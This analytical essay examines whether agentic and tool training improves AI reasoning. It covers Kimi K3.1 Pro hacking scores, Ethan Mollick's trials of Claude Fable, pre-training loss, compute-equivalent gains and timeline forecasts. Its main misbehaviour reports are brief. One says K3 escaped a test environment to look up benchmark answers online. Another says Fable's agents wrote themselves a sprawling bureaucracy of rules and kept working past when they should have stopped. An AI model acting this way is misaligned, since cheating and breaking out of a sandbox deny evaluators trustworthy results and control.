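- **The starting point may be misleading.** The Decoder reports that British and American government institutes found K3 far behind leading US models at writing exploits, and it suggests distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, as a possible cause. If the stronger models rarely wrote exploits, K3 may have been unusually weak at hacking for its general ability and could catch up quickly.
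- **The model had other sources of knowledge.** According to 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) ("Kimi wants everything, but its chips are limited"), Moonshot did no new pre-training. The new model therefore kept whatever K3 had read about hacking, and RL may only have brought it out.
- **RL was not the only change.** *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) ("Kimi K3.1 Pro released") explains that Moonshot also removed cyberattack data from mid-training, a stage between pre-training and RL. The new model therefore seems to have had different mid-training from K3 as well as more RL.
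- **Some relevant practice probably remained.** A filter for cyberattacks would have to leave in a great deal of debugging, or the model would become worse at programming.

Another of Moonshot's results is hard to reconcile with a large general gain, because scores on its internal test of long programming tasks rose only from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro. The hacking score rose about nine times as much, which is surprising if better programming caused the improvement. The hacking test may be more sensitive at this level of ability, so that a small improvement in skill lets a model solve many more tasks. Cheating is another possibility, since Constantin reports that K3 once escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

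Even if transfer explains the whole gain, it was transfer from some tasks with tools to another. The new model nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, with 65.7% against 66.4%. Without tools, it scored 39.4% on HLE-Diamond, while *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* gives 65.8% for a commercial rival. Extensive RL on agentic work brought Moonshot nearly level with a leading developer at one kind of agentic task without closing the gap in no-tool reasoning. But the model was just as far behind on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild whole programs, so it doesn't lag only on tasks without tools.

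### Expert work with uneven judgement

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies how people use AI, defines AGI as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this definition. He had early access to the model and tried it on work from very different fields.

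Mollick asked Fable to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games that worked on the first try. He also asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year with 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would use the public agendas of 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers about coming park and water projects. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had written the plan, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

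The weaknesses he found were mostly in taste and judgement. When he asked for an enjoyable version of a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, Fable first produced an accurate but joyless website. Its next attempt included a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it detected none of them itself, even though it had set other agents to criticise every word and check the facts.

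Another of Mollick's trials failed in a similar way. According to 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) ("A Wharton professor said 'polish', and Claude wrote itself 87,000 words of rules"), a group of agents led by Fable built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. He told them to stop adding worlds and improve the existing ones. The agents responded by setting up an elaborate bureaucracy, and kept working past the point where they should have stopped.

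One person ran these trials, without a comparison model. Still, the results look like the outcome Amodei said would count against him, in which models master what a program can check and progress unevenly elsewhere. A program can check whether a game runs or a quotation matches its source, but not whether a course is dull. Marcus also expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to verify. Fable's business plan is a counterexample, because it was good even though no program can reliably score one. General training may therefore have improved judgement too, but more slowly than skills with checkable results.

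### What perplexity misses

The obvious way to find out what agentic training contributes is an ablation, in which developers train a model again with one ingredient left out, but frontier developers seldom publish the results. Outside evaluators can often reveal little of what they see, too. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from using it. Moonshot's pair of hacking scores is a rare exception, but that experiment left out a subject, not the use of tools.

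Developers have recently published models' pre-training loss, which helps separate pre-training from what follows it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of choices, so a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using such measures to set limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but leaves out everything a model learns through RL.

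oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Anthropic's research"), a summary of Kaplan's article, gives the loss of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the others but scored below o1 and o3. Training after the first stage can evidently raise scores substantially on a wide range of benchmarks.

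But this is better evidence for RL than for tools. OpenAI released o1 as a model that reasoned in text, and o3 was its first reasoning model trained to use all of ChatGPT's tools. The index rose by 15.5 points before o3 and by 6.5 points with it. The second rise also reflects more RL of other kinds, so tool training may have contributed much less than 6.5 points. Tool training may also have helped in ways the index doesn't capture, since the index includes few tasks that take as long as a freelance project.

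Kaplan also stated that algorithmic progress, which means getting more ability from the same amount of computation, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Ever-larger training runs are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement. But algorithmic progress includes better network designs, better data, reasoning practice and tool training, so Kaplan's statement is compatible with almost any view of the feedback claim.

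### Putting a gain in terms of computation

Forecasters need a way to compare tool training with other sources of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed one, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to improve its score as much as a given technique does.

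Suppose that in the invented experiment at the beginning, ten times as much training computation would add 20 points to the test score. A gain of g points is then equivalent to multiplying training computation by 10^(g/20). The table converts three of the experiment's gains into these multipliers.

| Comparison | Gain (points) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Switching tools on, with no training | 20 | 10 |
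| Tool training and tools together | 35 | about 56 |
| Tool training over text training, no tools | 2 | about 1.26 |

A forecaster could truthfully report any of these numbers as the value of tools. Only the last one, which is equivalent to 26% more computation rather than 56 times as much, measures the claim about feedback.

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they reviewed improved performance as much as increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. Adding a technique usually took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. These estimates come from published results rather than new experiments, and they cover tools, prompting and several other techniques. They give good reason to expect rapid progress in what systems can do, but the measure depends heavily on the benchmark. For example,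 no amount of extra pre-training would match a search tool on a question about today's weather.

### Three different timelines

A forecaster could expect agentic training to produce gains in any of three ways. The gains might compound, if each improvement in acting makes the next improvement in reasoning easier, and vice versa. They might be a one-off, ending once "unhobbling" has brought out the ability a model already has. Or they might come one environment at a time, with each new job needing its own training.

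Acting and reasoning can improve each other without compounding much. Suppose each point of improvement in acting adds *a* points to reasoning, and each point in reasoning adds *b* points to acting. One point of direct improvement in acting then grows to 1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *ab*) if *ab* is below 1. With the earlier example's transfer rates, 10% from acting to reasoning and 60% from reasoning to acting, *ab* is 0.06 and the total is about 1.06 points, so the loop adds only about 6%. If both rates were 80%, the total would be about 2.8 points.

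The difference also shows up in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If a forecaster thinks a model needs a horizon about 1,000 times longer than today's, that is about ten more doublings.

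| Assumption | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Steady progress, one doubling every four months | 40 months |
| Compounding: each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months | 26 months |
| One-off gain: three doublings at once, then one every seven months | 49 months |

In the compounding case, even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 40 months, because 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. A modest-looking assumption about acceleration can therefore largely determine a forecast.

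If models improve one training environment at a time, they will become good at different kinds of work at different times. For example, if the economy contained 1,000 sufficiently different kinds of computer work and developers could build good training for 100 a year, covering them all would take ten years. A forecaster with this view should pay more attention to spending on environments than to benchmark trends, and expect models to remain poor at new kinds of work until someone trains them for it.

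### What past trends can decide

The clearest sign of compounding would be progress that keeps accelerating. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year at the frontier after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis of the index, the acceleration begins in April 2024, and METR's time horizon shows a similar but smaller speed-up that October. So progress seems to have become faster at roughly the time when developers put more effort into RL.

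But compounding predicts continued acceleration rather than a single speedup followed by a steady rate. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examined companies separately. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and then continued at a steady rate. Anthropic's did much the same in late 2025 and then caught up. Some observers attributed Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic may simply have started large-scale RL for reasoning later.

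The scores in Kaplan's article fit this quite well. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had about the same pre-training loss and scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first reasoning model, yet it gained only 7 points, less than half of what OpenAI gained with o1. But one change at each of two companies is very little evidence, and a series of one-off gains from different techniques could look the same as slow compounding.

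*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, relied partly on compounding. Its timeline forecast extended METR's trend and gave considerable weight to each doubling in task length taking less time than the last. One reason was that a model may need fewer new skills to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. This resembles the argument that long tasks train general habits.

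The scenario's acceleration, however, came mainly from AI systems writing code and running experiments, which sped up the development of better AI systems. That could happen even if tool practice never improved reasoning, because a better programmer is useful to a research team whether or not it can solve geometry problems. A short timeline from such a model therefore doesn't imply that the feedback claim is true.

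Forecasters disagree about how strong this research effect already is. Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. METR (2026) points out that capability trends show such an effect only after it has produced a finished model. To measure it, researchers also have to estimate and subtract the contributions of human work and computation. They would have to subtract the contribution of tool training too.

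### How earlier forecasts fared

Extrapolating the trend from before reasoning models would have underestimated later progress. The best reasoning model in September 2024, o1-mini, scored 136.6 on Epoch AI's index. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, the frontier would have reached about 144 by November 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month. A forecaster who treated agentic and reasoning training as minor additions would have failed to predict most of this rise, though the gap doesn't show which of the two mattered.

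*AI 2027*, by contrast, at first overestimated the pace of progress. It forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer software, by the middle of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 66% that November. When the forecasters graded their 2025 predictions, they found that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they expected. They had already pushed back their forecast for fully automated coding by several years. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues again thought that AI systems better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

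Aschenbrenner expected in 2024 that AI would work like a remote colleague by 2027. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index now does acceptable work on about 40% of projects, up from 2.5%, which makes his forecast look much better than it did. ARC Prize's forecast about a more fundamental ability, how efficiently models could learn a new game, proved too pessimistic within months of the test's launch.
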